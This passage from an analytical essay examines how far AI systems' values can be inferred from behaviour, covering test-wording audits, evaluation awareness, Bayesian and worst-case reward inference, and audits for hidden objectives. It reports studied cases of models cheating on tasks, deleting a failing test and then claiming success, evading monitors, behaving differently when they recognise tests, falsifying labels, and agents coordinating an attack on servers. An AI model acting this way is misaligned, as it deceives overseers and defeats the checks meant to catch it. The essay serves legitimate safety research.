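A low score doesn't always mean that the wording matters. Suppose the model's true rate of choosing honesty is 60% in every version, and the tester collects only 100 answers to each. A version's result is significant only if at least 60 answers favour honesty, which happens about 54% of the time. On average, only 13 of the 24 versions will pass, even though the model's preference is stable. Li's example, the psychology experiment with two ways of cleaning the data, has a similar weakness. The estimated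 effects are 0.48 (standard error 0.17) and 0.06 (standard error 0.14), so both are positive but only one is significant.

A tester can also get a model to pass the audit by choosing favourable versions. Adding 20 more versions with honesty listed first would raise the score in the example from 20 out of 24 to 40 out of 44, or 91%. Fixing a balanced list in advance prevents this, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design of such experiments before running them. Even without this kind of selection, a pass can hide a serious problem, because a model that behaves safely in 22 versions and dangerously in two scores 92%. If users mostly encounter conditions like those two, the score is misleading.

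The audit can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same answers, or detect an error that all the versions share. If all 24 listed honesty second, a bias towards the second option could produce the whole result. Personality questionnaires provide a real example. People who agree with "I am talkative" tend to disagree with "I am quiet", but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports that response bias accounts for much of the apparent consistency in models' answers. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the results for 56 models, scores on statements worded in opposite directions correlated at 0.61 to 0.81 in models and −0.69 to −0.82 in people. A tester who tried many wordings of "I am talkative" might mistake a tendency to agree for a very stable trait.

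## Where the comparison with economic aggregates fails

A critic of behavioural testing might borrow the economists' results and argue as follows:

1. Economic totals leave individual preferences undetermined.
2. A language model's outputs are like economic totals, because they come from very many runs in very many situations.
3. So a model's outputs leave its values undetermined in the same way.

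The first premise holds unless the economist adds assumptions, as the example of two populations with identical market demand showed. The conclusion is partly true even if the second premise is false, because potential shaping and unknown rationality leave objectives undetermined even when an observer watches just one agent. But the words "in the same way" depend on the second premise. If outputs are like totals, the ambiguity comes from adding up different agents, and an observer can remove it by separating them.

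### What a tester can do with software

Economists observe market demand as a total across buyers. Nobody can find out what one buyer would have done that morning at a lower price, or wipe the buyer's memory and ask again. But a tester can run a language model on its own, return it to the same starting point, change one sentence of the prompt and run it again. Developers can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

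*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that exploits this. Developers take real conversations, remove identifying details, and have a new model continue from the original opening. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

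If the flags are independent, that difference is nearly four standard errors. Both models faced the same tasks, so a change in what the staff asked for can't explain it. An economist would need two copies of the same population to make the same comparison. The method could still miss a model that gradually steers long tasks towards trouble, because other models wrote everything before the final turn.

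These advantages belong mostly to developers. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data about real use are often available only to the companies that built the models. No amount of control lets a tester distinguish between two objectives that predict the same behaviour in every situation the tester can create.

### Copies that share their errors

It is cheap to collect 10,000 answers from a model, but they don't carry the same information as answers from 10,000 people. People react differently to an odd phrase in a question, and many of their reactions cancel. Copies of a model all react as one respondent would. Suppose a tester uses m prompts, collects k answers to each and averages the results. The expected squared error is

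b² + σ_w²/m + σ_s²/(mk),

where b is a bias that all the prompts share, σ_w is the spread of the effects peculiar to single prompts, and σ_s is the sampling noise in one answer.

For a yes-or-no question with answers near 50%, σ_s is about 50 percentage points. Let b be 3 points and σ_w 8 points. With 10,000 answers to one prompt, the typical error is about 8.6 points, although a naive calculation from the sample size gives a standard error of 0.5. With 400 answers to each of 25 prompts, the typical error falls to 3.4 points. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 3 unless some of them lack the shared bias. A leading question biases a poll of people too, but a pollster can also reduce the term σ_w²/m by asking more people, whereas someone testing copies can reduce it only by writing new prompts.

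METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. A harness is the program that passes tasks to a model and runs its actions. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR believes that cheating rates can depend on the harness's prompts as well as the model's own tendencies. Repeating the runs can't separate these two influences, because every run uses the same prompts. Comparing models on one harness removes the prompts' effect only if the prompts affect every model equally.

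Shared errors also matter after release. Mistakes by millions of independent shoppers mostly cancel in the total, but copies of a model can all make the same mistake in the same week. Copies can also act together. In the summer of 2026, according to the news site Transformer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Testing one copy alone makes the experiment easier to control but does not show how copies interact.

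### Missing preferences and rare acts

Economists usually assume that each shopper has preferences, and ask only what they are. They have reasons beyond the sales data to assume this, since shoppers get hungry and cold, can describe what they want, and resemble the economist. Nobody can take for granted that a language model has preferences. The largest models' forced choices fit a utility function fairly well, but that function may not guide what the same model does in another kind of task. If so, the question of which objective the model "really" has may have no answer.

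Højmark and colleagues allow for this by defining reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, because a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat and reason about its grader in programming tasks that resemble its training. Human preferences also depend on context, so this is partly a difference of degree. But a person who is frugal at work and extravagant on holiday still has only one bank account, which forces some trade-off between the two. Nothing comparable forces a trade-off between a model's behaviours in separate conversations.

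The two observers also need different things from their data. A finance ministry that raises fuel tax wants to predict total sales to within a few per cent, and its forecast is still good if one driver in 10,000 takes up smuggling. For AI safety, behaviour that rare may be the whole problem. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra would take about 630 seriously objectionable actions in a million similar tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2%, and of overstating success in another 2% or so. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The two studies used different definitions and models, so their rates aren't comparable.

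Some economists study rare events, such as bank runs, and they have the same difficulty as AI testers. Both can learn little from past averages about a situation that has not yet occurred.

### When the observer changes the behaviour

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of their policies, because people's behaviour can change when policy does. This became known as the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 4% in years when inflation happens to reach 4%. A government that sees this pattern in its records might aim for 4% inflation every year to keep unemployment at 4%. People would then come to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment would return to 5%.

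Lucas's remedy was to estimate what stays the same when policy changes, above all people's preferences, and to use those estimates to calculate how people would behave under the new policy. An AI tester can't start from the system's preferences, because those are what the tester is trying to infer. Testing may also change the system's behaviour, since a test can differ visibly from ordinary use and its result may decide whether developers release the system or retrain it. Lucas's economists mostly avoided this problem, because recording the price of bread doesn't change who buys it.

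Write b for what the system believes about its observers, including whether they are testing it and what they want to see. The forward map then takes the reward function R and the belief b to a policy

π(a | s, b).

The tester helps to determine b, the system's beliefs, by designing the test. A tester who ignores b and infers R from behaviour in the test assumes that the system believes the same things in ordinary use.

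Models can often tell alignment tests from real deployment. The UK AI Security Institute made its test environment realistic enough that models couldn't reliably distinguish real deployment data from ordinary tasks run inside it. When prompted, though, they still reliably distinguished alignment tests from harmless deployment data. The likely reason is the content of the tests, since users rarely give an assistant a chance to sabotage safety research.

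Evaluation awareness has also been rising. In six test environments run by Apollo Research at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its results on most alignment tests were about the same as GPT-6 Astra's.

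Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The model's greater awareness of being tested is a reason to trust the scores less, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse than its predecessor outside the tests.

Recognising a test need not change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, both in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance considerably, and telling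 it a false purpose worsened it. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models that found a larger effect from adding one sentence to a programming task with a deliberately tempting shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. The results may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the sentence hints at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that there is one. peralice calls the work tentative, and Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in another programming task that wasn't designed as a trap.

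If an observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the line changes the inferred difference in value between taking and refusing the shortcut by 1.92 for Fable 5.2 and by 0.16 for Fable 5.1. Neither of Fable 5.2's rates is the "true" one. The model may care what observers think, or it may have taken the line as a hint that the shortcut was forbidden. These explanations predict different behaviour when nobody is watching.

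A good result is hard to interpret when a model often recognises tests. In one of Apollo's environments, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment either way, citing the model's awareness of being tested and the short time it had for testing.

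Awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express can greatly change what a low rate of misbehaviour implies. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of test runs, and never when it recognises the test. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 0.4% of the rest, which is still reassuring. If it recognises 99% of them, the rate in the rest is 20%, and at 99.8% it is 100%. The share of samples in which the model mentions a test is only a rough guide to how many it recognised, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

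Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network, and the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test overstates the danger. But UK AISI points out that in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking forbidden actions.

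Anthropic tries to measure awareness that influences decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the audit results for it.

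Rerunning real tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Among tasks in which neither model expressed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain its better record, but it might have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

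Another limitation of ordinary tasks is that few offer a chance to do great harm. Testers usually have to invent such chances, and models can recognise invented ones more easily. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that better measures of awareness can't avoid this difficulty, because checking any such measure requires data from deployment. Højmark and colleagues partly avoided it by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. When they stated a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

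### Where outputs do behave like totals

The comparison with economics works much better for statistics about how the public uses a model. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. It counted as a value any normative consideration that a response stated or demonstrated. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a parent who asks for tips on looking after a new baby, and says the answer might emphasise either safety or convenience.

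AI News' *How does AI judge* explains that the procedure removes personal information, then language models summarise each conversation and extract the values. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 values this way, sorted them into a taxonomy and examined how they varied with context. That total depends partly on how finely the extracting model distinguishes, say, "clarity" from "clear communication", so it is not a count of separate objectives.

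A frequency in such data depends on what users ask as well as on the model. Suppose a model expresses caution in 60% of conversations about health and 10% of those about programming. If a fifth of its conversations are about health and the rest are about programming, caution appears in 20% overall. If the health share doubles, caution appears in 30%, although the model hasn't changed. A new model could also be less cautious about health than the old one while the overall figure stays the same, because more people ask about health.

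Economists know when this kind of mixing is harmless. Chiappori and Ekeland describe Giovanni Antonelli's 1886 result that, for total demand to depend only on total income, moving a dollar from one person to another must never change what the group buys. For a language model, the corresponding condition is that replacing a conversation with one of a different kind never changes the expected count of any value. Huang and colleagues found that values vary with context, so this condition fails.

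Breaking the data down by topic removes some of the mixing, but users differ within a topic too. If half of all users want blunt advice and half want tact, a model that gives each user what they want and a model that picks a style at random both produce blunt advice half the time. No one could tell from the totals which model adapts to its users. Unlike an economist who has only market totals, anyone with access to the conversations could tell the two apart by comparing each request with its reply. They could also rerun the same conversation with the request for bluntness changed to one for tact, to find out whether the user's attitude caused the reply.

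The model itself may also be a mixture. Language models learn from text by a vast number of people and can write in many voices, or personas. Training as an assistant makes one persona far more common, but others may still appear in some contexts. If persona i would follow the policy πᵢ and has the weight wᵢ(s) in situation s, the model's policy is

π(a | s) = w₁(s)π₁(a | s) + … + wₙ(s)πₙ(a | s).

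Describing a model's behaviour as a weighted sum over personas resembles describing market demand as a sum over consumers. But consumers' shares of income change slowly, whereas one sentence in a prompt could move nearly all the weight from one persona to another. The formula, like a patchwork of motives, is also so flexible that its fit to the behaviour is not by itself evidence of personas.

Totals discard information about personas that individual conversations contain. Suppose a model has two personas, one that always favours honesty over loyalty and one that always does the reverse, and one of them is picked at random at the start of each conversation. Another model has no personas and chooses at random for every answer. With one question per conversation, both models choose honesty half the time. With two unrelated dilemmas per conversation, the answers always agree for the model with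 personas, but only half the time for the other. Agreement doesn't prove that a model has personas, because its first answer may influence its second. A tester can check for this by writing the first answer for the model and seeing whether the second agrees with it.

### Conservation laws and software

Li blames the ill-posedness of social science on its lack of conservation laws, which he calls "natural regularizers" in physics. If he were right, it would matter whether software is more like physics or more like society.

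Conservation laws restrict how a system can change, but they don't necessarily let us reconstruct its past. In an insulated metal rod, the total heat stays constant, but fine differences in temperature fade so quickly that a measurement an hour later may give no clue to where the heat started. Contrary to what Li's contrast implies, economies also have exact constraints, such as Walras's law. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result shows that economic aggregates can satisfy these constraints and still reveal almost nothing about individual preferences.

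Software has stricter regularities than an economy does. A model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, and with the same inputs, random numbers and order of arithmetic it gives the same output. This makes experiments more repeatable than in economics, but it only makes the mapping from values to behaviour regular, not the inverse mapping from behaviour to values. The rule that probabilities add up to 1 even contributes to the ambiguity, because it leaves a policy with too few independent numbers to determine R(s, a).

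Li's substitutes for conservation laws, such as the multiverse audit, restrict the researcher rather than the system, so they don't rule out any of the objectives that fit the system's answers.

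## What can be inferred when the problem is ill-posed

Inferring a system's values from its behaviour is ill-posed if the observer admits every reward function and every behavioural model. But ill-posed problems can have reliable answers when the observer adds assumptions. Doctors who reconstruct the inside of a patient's chest from voltages at the skin are solving an ill-posed problem, and they get usable images by assuming, for instance, that neighbouring points usually conduct electricity about equally well. A sceptic about behavioural testing therefore cannot show that conclusions about a system's values are unreliable just by showing that the problem is ill-posed.

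A more careful version of the second premise is harder to dismiss. Maclaren and Nicholson argue that data can be used to estimate a quantity only if the problem meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. Uniqueness isn't enough, because only an observer who knew the exact probabilities behind the data could use a discontinuous inverse. Estimation therefore requires restrictions on the candidate causes, and the estimate is only as reliable as those restrictions. Engineers can test the restrictions built into a scanner by scanning an object whose contents they know. A similar test is much harder for AI, because the only systems whose values are even roughly known are those that researchers have deliberately trained to have particular values.

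The sceptic's conclusion is also too broad, because we can sometimes predict reliably what a system will do without being able to identify its objective. This is the case when the only ambiguity in its reward function comes from potential shaping.

### Adding a prior assumption

The classic way to stabilise an ill-posed problem is Tikhonov regularisation, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. It looks for a cause that fits the data reasonably well and is also small, or close to some reference value. For the equations x + y = b₁ and x + 1.001y = b₂, it minimises

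(x + y − b₁)² + (x + 1.001y − b₂)² + λ(x² + y²).

The first two terms measure the misfit and the third penalises large solutions, with a weight λ that the analyst chooses. With λ = 0.0001 and measurements of 2 and 2.001, the solution is x = 1.000 and y = 1.000. Changing the second measurement to 2.002 now moves the solution only to x = 0.997 and y = 1.003, rather than to x = 0 and y = 2 as it did without the penalty. The new solution still reproduces both measurements to within 0.001.

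For a linear problem like this one, the penalised sum has exactly one minimum for any data, and that minimum changes continuously with the data, so all three of Hadamard's conditions hold. (If the forward map is nonlinear, as it is for agents, there may be several minima.) But a stable answer can still be wrong. If 2.002 was the correct measurement, the true solution is x = 0 and y = 2, and the regularised answer is off by about 1 in both unknowns.

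An analyst can change the penalty to see how much of the answer depends on it. Suppose the penalty is based on distance from x = 0 and y = 2 instead of distance from zero. With the original measurements of 2 and 2.001, the answer becomes x = 0.002 and y = 1.997. The sum of x and y has hardly changed, so it comes from the data, but the way it is divided between them has changed greatly, so that comes from the choice of penalty.

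Bayesian inference expresses the assumption as a prior, the probabilities the observer assigns to possible causes before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior. If the prior and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, the most probable answer is the same as Tikhonov's, and λ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the prior. The posterior also shows what remains uncertain. Suppose x and y have independent priors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurements have a standard error of 0.001. Before the data, x + y and x − y each have a standard deviation of 1.41. The data reduce it to less than 0.001 for x + y, but only to 1.26 for x − y.

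### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian inference to recover the objective of a language model. They trained a copy of a base model to score well with an automated toxicity classifier, so they knew what the copy's training had rewarded. Both models then continued prompts from a collection designed to study toxic text, writing about 20 tokens each time. The researchers treated each pair of continuations as if a judge had preferred the trained model's text, and applied the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences.

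The reward for a text o is θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text and θ is a list of unknown weights. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For models trained to be helpful, the same procedure gave 72.5% and 72.9%.

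The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train the base model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as when they trained it on the classifier itself. This test is the most convincing part of the study, because a reward function that distinguishes most pairs correctly can still fail when a model optimises it. An auditor of a real system could run the same training, but would have no known classifier to compare the results with. The method also needs a base model, and it infers how training changed that model's behaviour, which may reflect only part of the trained model's objective.

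The evidence that the procedure reduces ambiguity is weaker. Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which is lower when the posterior is narrower. It was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential rounds, although accuracy was similar. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation, not the data.

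That approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for. In the Bayesian version of the two equations, the standard deviation of x is 0.63, because x can rise if y falls. The approximation would give 0.0007, which is the uncertainty about x if y were known. A narrow posterior therefore does not by itself show that only one objective fits. An auditor could check by repeating the analysis with an approximation that lets the weights vary together, and with different priors.

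Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of the inferred reward and how unusual a text was compared with the training data. A linear model almost guarantees this, because uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect when the numbers representing the text are larger. An auditor can use the measure to flag unfamiliar text, but not to detect a reward that is wrong about familiar text when its uncertainty is low. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a linear form is restrictive for complex behaviour.

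### Whether Bayesian answers are stable

A Bayesian observer has to assume a behavioural model as well as a prior, and either may be slightly wrong. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) begins with a case where a slight error does little harm. A bag holds 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or 0.91, and an observer who thinks the bag holds 100 coins also gets 0.91.

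Owhadi and colleagues prove that inference can be far less robust when measurements vary continuously. Two observers with arbitrarily similar models can then draw opposite conclusions from the same data, however much data they have. Suppose an observer times an agent's response to nine decimal places, and any particular reading has a probability of one in a billion whether the agent has objective A or objective B. The reading is then no evidence for either objective. Now suppose a slightly different model gives an agent with objective A an extra one-in-a-million chance of producing exactly the time recorded. No event's probability differs by more than one in a million between the two models, but under the second model the reading is about 1,000 times as likely if the agent has objective A as if it has objective B.

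By contrast, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that a small enough change in the prior or in the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data, changes the posterior at most in proportion. The two results are compatible because they measure closeness differently. In the timing example, the log-likelihood of A rises by 6.9, so the altered model isn't close to the original by this second measure. Hong and colleagues, who cite both results, found the same contrast in reward inference.

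Which result matters in practice depends on the errors an observer is likely to make. Ordinary ignorance is unlikely to produce the altered timing model, because that model happens to favour a reading that nobody could have predicted. But in both papers, inference becomes more sensitive as the data become more informative. A compactness argument did restore stability for Boltzmann-rational agents who aren't almost indifferent, but limiting the set of candidates doesn't always restore it. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) gives an example of brittleness in which the set of possible models is compact, and remarks that the problem doesn't seem to be mainly due to Bayesian methods.

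Owhadi and colleagues find that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. This suggests sorting a model's answers into a few categories, such as "complied" and "refused", before drawing conclusions. Complete transcripts are also finite in number, but each one is so improbable that the same difficulty can arise as with the response times. Using categories discards any evidence in the details of the answers.

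More data won't correct a model of the wrong form. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior settles on the candidate closest to the true distribution, even if no candidate is right. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of fitting a bell curve to data that don't follow one. With enough data, the fitted curve has the correct mean and standard deviation. Under that curve, the probability of a result more than six standard deviations from the mean is about 2 in a billion, but another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation could produce one as often as 1 time in 36. A tester who fitted a bell curve to harmfulness scores could therefore be right about typical outputs but underestimate the probability of the worst ones by a factor of up to 14 million.

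### When an observer can rule out an action

An observer who can't justify a prior can instead keep every explanation that fits the data and work out what they all imply. Any conclusion they share holds whichever of them is correct, even though the data can't single one out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies this idea to an AI system that chooses between two medical treatments. The observer knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover, but not what the system believes would happen in conditions it has never encountered.

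There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a given patient is. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure level | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Suppose doctors now give everyone a second drug that holds blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so they respond as before. Types 2, 3 and 5 were not, and no observation shows how they would respond.

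The system might believe that, with the drug, treatment 1 would work for types 3 and 5 and treatment 0 for none of these three types. It would then expect treatment 1 to cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 to cure 20%. Or it might believe that treatment 0 would work for all three types and treatment 1 for none. It would then expect treatment 1 to cure 40% and treatment 0 to cure 80%. Both sets of beliefs fit the original data perfectly, but they lead the system to choose different treatments.

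The data still limit what the system can believe. Across the whole population, types 1 and 4 give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points. The other three types make up 60% of patients, so they can change the lead by at most 60 points in either direction. The system must therefore believe that treatment 1's lead is between −40 and +80 points. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

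The general rule follows the same reasoning. Suppose someone fixes a variable at the value z, and the system learns nothing else about the case before it acts. The observer can rule out an action d* exactly when some other action d satisfies

P(success and z | d) − P(success and z | d*) > 1 − P(z | d*).

The left-hand side is the lead of d in cases where the variable already had the value z, and the right-hand side is the share of cases the observer knows nothing about. If 90% of patients were naturally at level 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 50%, the lead would be 72 − 45 = 27 points and the unknown share 10%. The system would then choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the other 10%. If treatment 0 were dangerous, the observer would have a useful guarantee without needing to know the system's beliefs.

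The guarantee assumes that the system is right about the effects of its actions under the original conditions, picks the action with the highest expected success, and wants what the observer has measured. The paper also calculates the effect of relaxing these assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the original conditions can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, treatment 1's lowest possible lead falls from −40 to about −55 points. If the system instead pursues its own idea of health, and at least 90% of patients with the measured sign of recovery are healthy in that sense, the lowest possible lead is −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured one, the lead can be as low as −100, and the data rule out nothing.

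An observer could check the first assumption by asking the system to predict the results of treatments and comparing its predictions with the outcomes. The last assumption is harder to check because it concerns the system's values. Observing the system in more environments narrows the bounds. But if the system learns that conditions have changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any action, no matter how much data they have from before the change.

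Some beliefs have no useful bounds. One example is whether the system thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. The paper proves that the possible answers always span a range as wide as the whole utility scale. It claims tighter bounds for beliefs about harm, meaning cases where the default treatment would have worked and the chosen one doesn't. However, the printed formula can't be right, because it gives a harm of 1 instead of 0 when both treatments always work. The correct bounds follow from elementary probability. If the default works for a share a of patients and the chosen treatment for a share b, the harm is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b.

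### Choosing for the worst case

The same approach works when the reward function is unknown. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the available evidence and choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. If the answer is a single number and these reward functions give values from m to M, the best choice is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the error is at most (M − m)/2.

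In their example, Alice travels along a road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An observer who doesn't know these values wants to estimate how much better Alice would do by always steering right than by always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The observer has six demonstrations and comparisons in total, and the reward functions that fit them give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An observer who picked one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64.

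An error of up to 0.82 is still large, and since the range includes zero, the observer doesn't know which policy Alice prefers. But the observer does know how uncertain the answer is and can decide whether to collect more evidence. In their theory of harmless ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues consider only whether every reward function that fits is equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli add a measure of how much the differences matter when the reward functions are not equivalent.

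Their method can assume that Alice's demonstration came within some margin t of the best possible result, rather than that she is Boltzmann-rational. The bounds then depend on t, and setting it too low may exclude her true reward function. An observer would notice some of these mistakes because no reward function would fit all the evidence. The observer could also leave a few comparisons out of the inference and check whether Alice's answers to them fall within the predicted ranges.

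Stability needs a further condition, because a small sampling error could make evidence contradictory if it is only just consistent. When the observer has to estimate policies from samples, Lazzati and Metelli assume that at least one reward function satisfies every constraint by a margin ξ. The number of samples their theorem requires grows with 1/ξ², so halving the margin quadruples the number.

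### Evidence from inside the system

Examining a network's internal workings can help restore uniqueness if researchers interpret them correctly. Researchers can test their methods on models in which someone else has planted objectives.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, and found that it exploited the other five as well. This is evidence of a general objective, since 47 separate habits would not have extended to flaws that the model had only read about.

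Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can try to label. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover the objective.

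The result shows that an audit can find a hidden objective that conversation alone may miss. Only one team was limited to conversation, so the result is weak evidence about how often conversation fails. It also doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped, because the successful teams could also read the training data, which explicitly described the flaws. If a system acquired an objective gradually from its rewards, there might be no such text to find, and its internal components might be harder to label.

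Explanations of a network's internal workings can also fail to be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It can also check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

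Méloux and colleagues found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one matched, and the same algorithm could match different patterns of activity. These explanations all met the field's usual standards, so meeting those standards doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

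It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. An explanation of a function with two true-or-false inputs can be tested on only four cases. A language model provides an enormous number of cases, and testing on more of them should eliminate more false explanations. But a language model also has far more components from which to build alternative explanations, and nobody can check all of those explanations.

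Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, because it might be enough to predict what a network does and how it responds to changes. This standard is reasonable for safety if the changes include the ones that matter. Suppose a component of a coding assistant represents the grader's approval under one explanation and measures code quality under another. Researchers could alter the component and watch what happens when approval and quality conflict. Højmark and colleagues create the same kind of conflict by teaching models opposite beliefs about graders and users, which doesn't require finding the component first.
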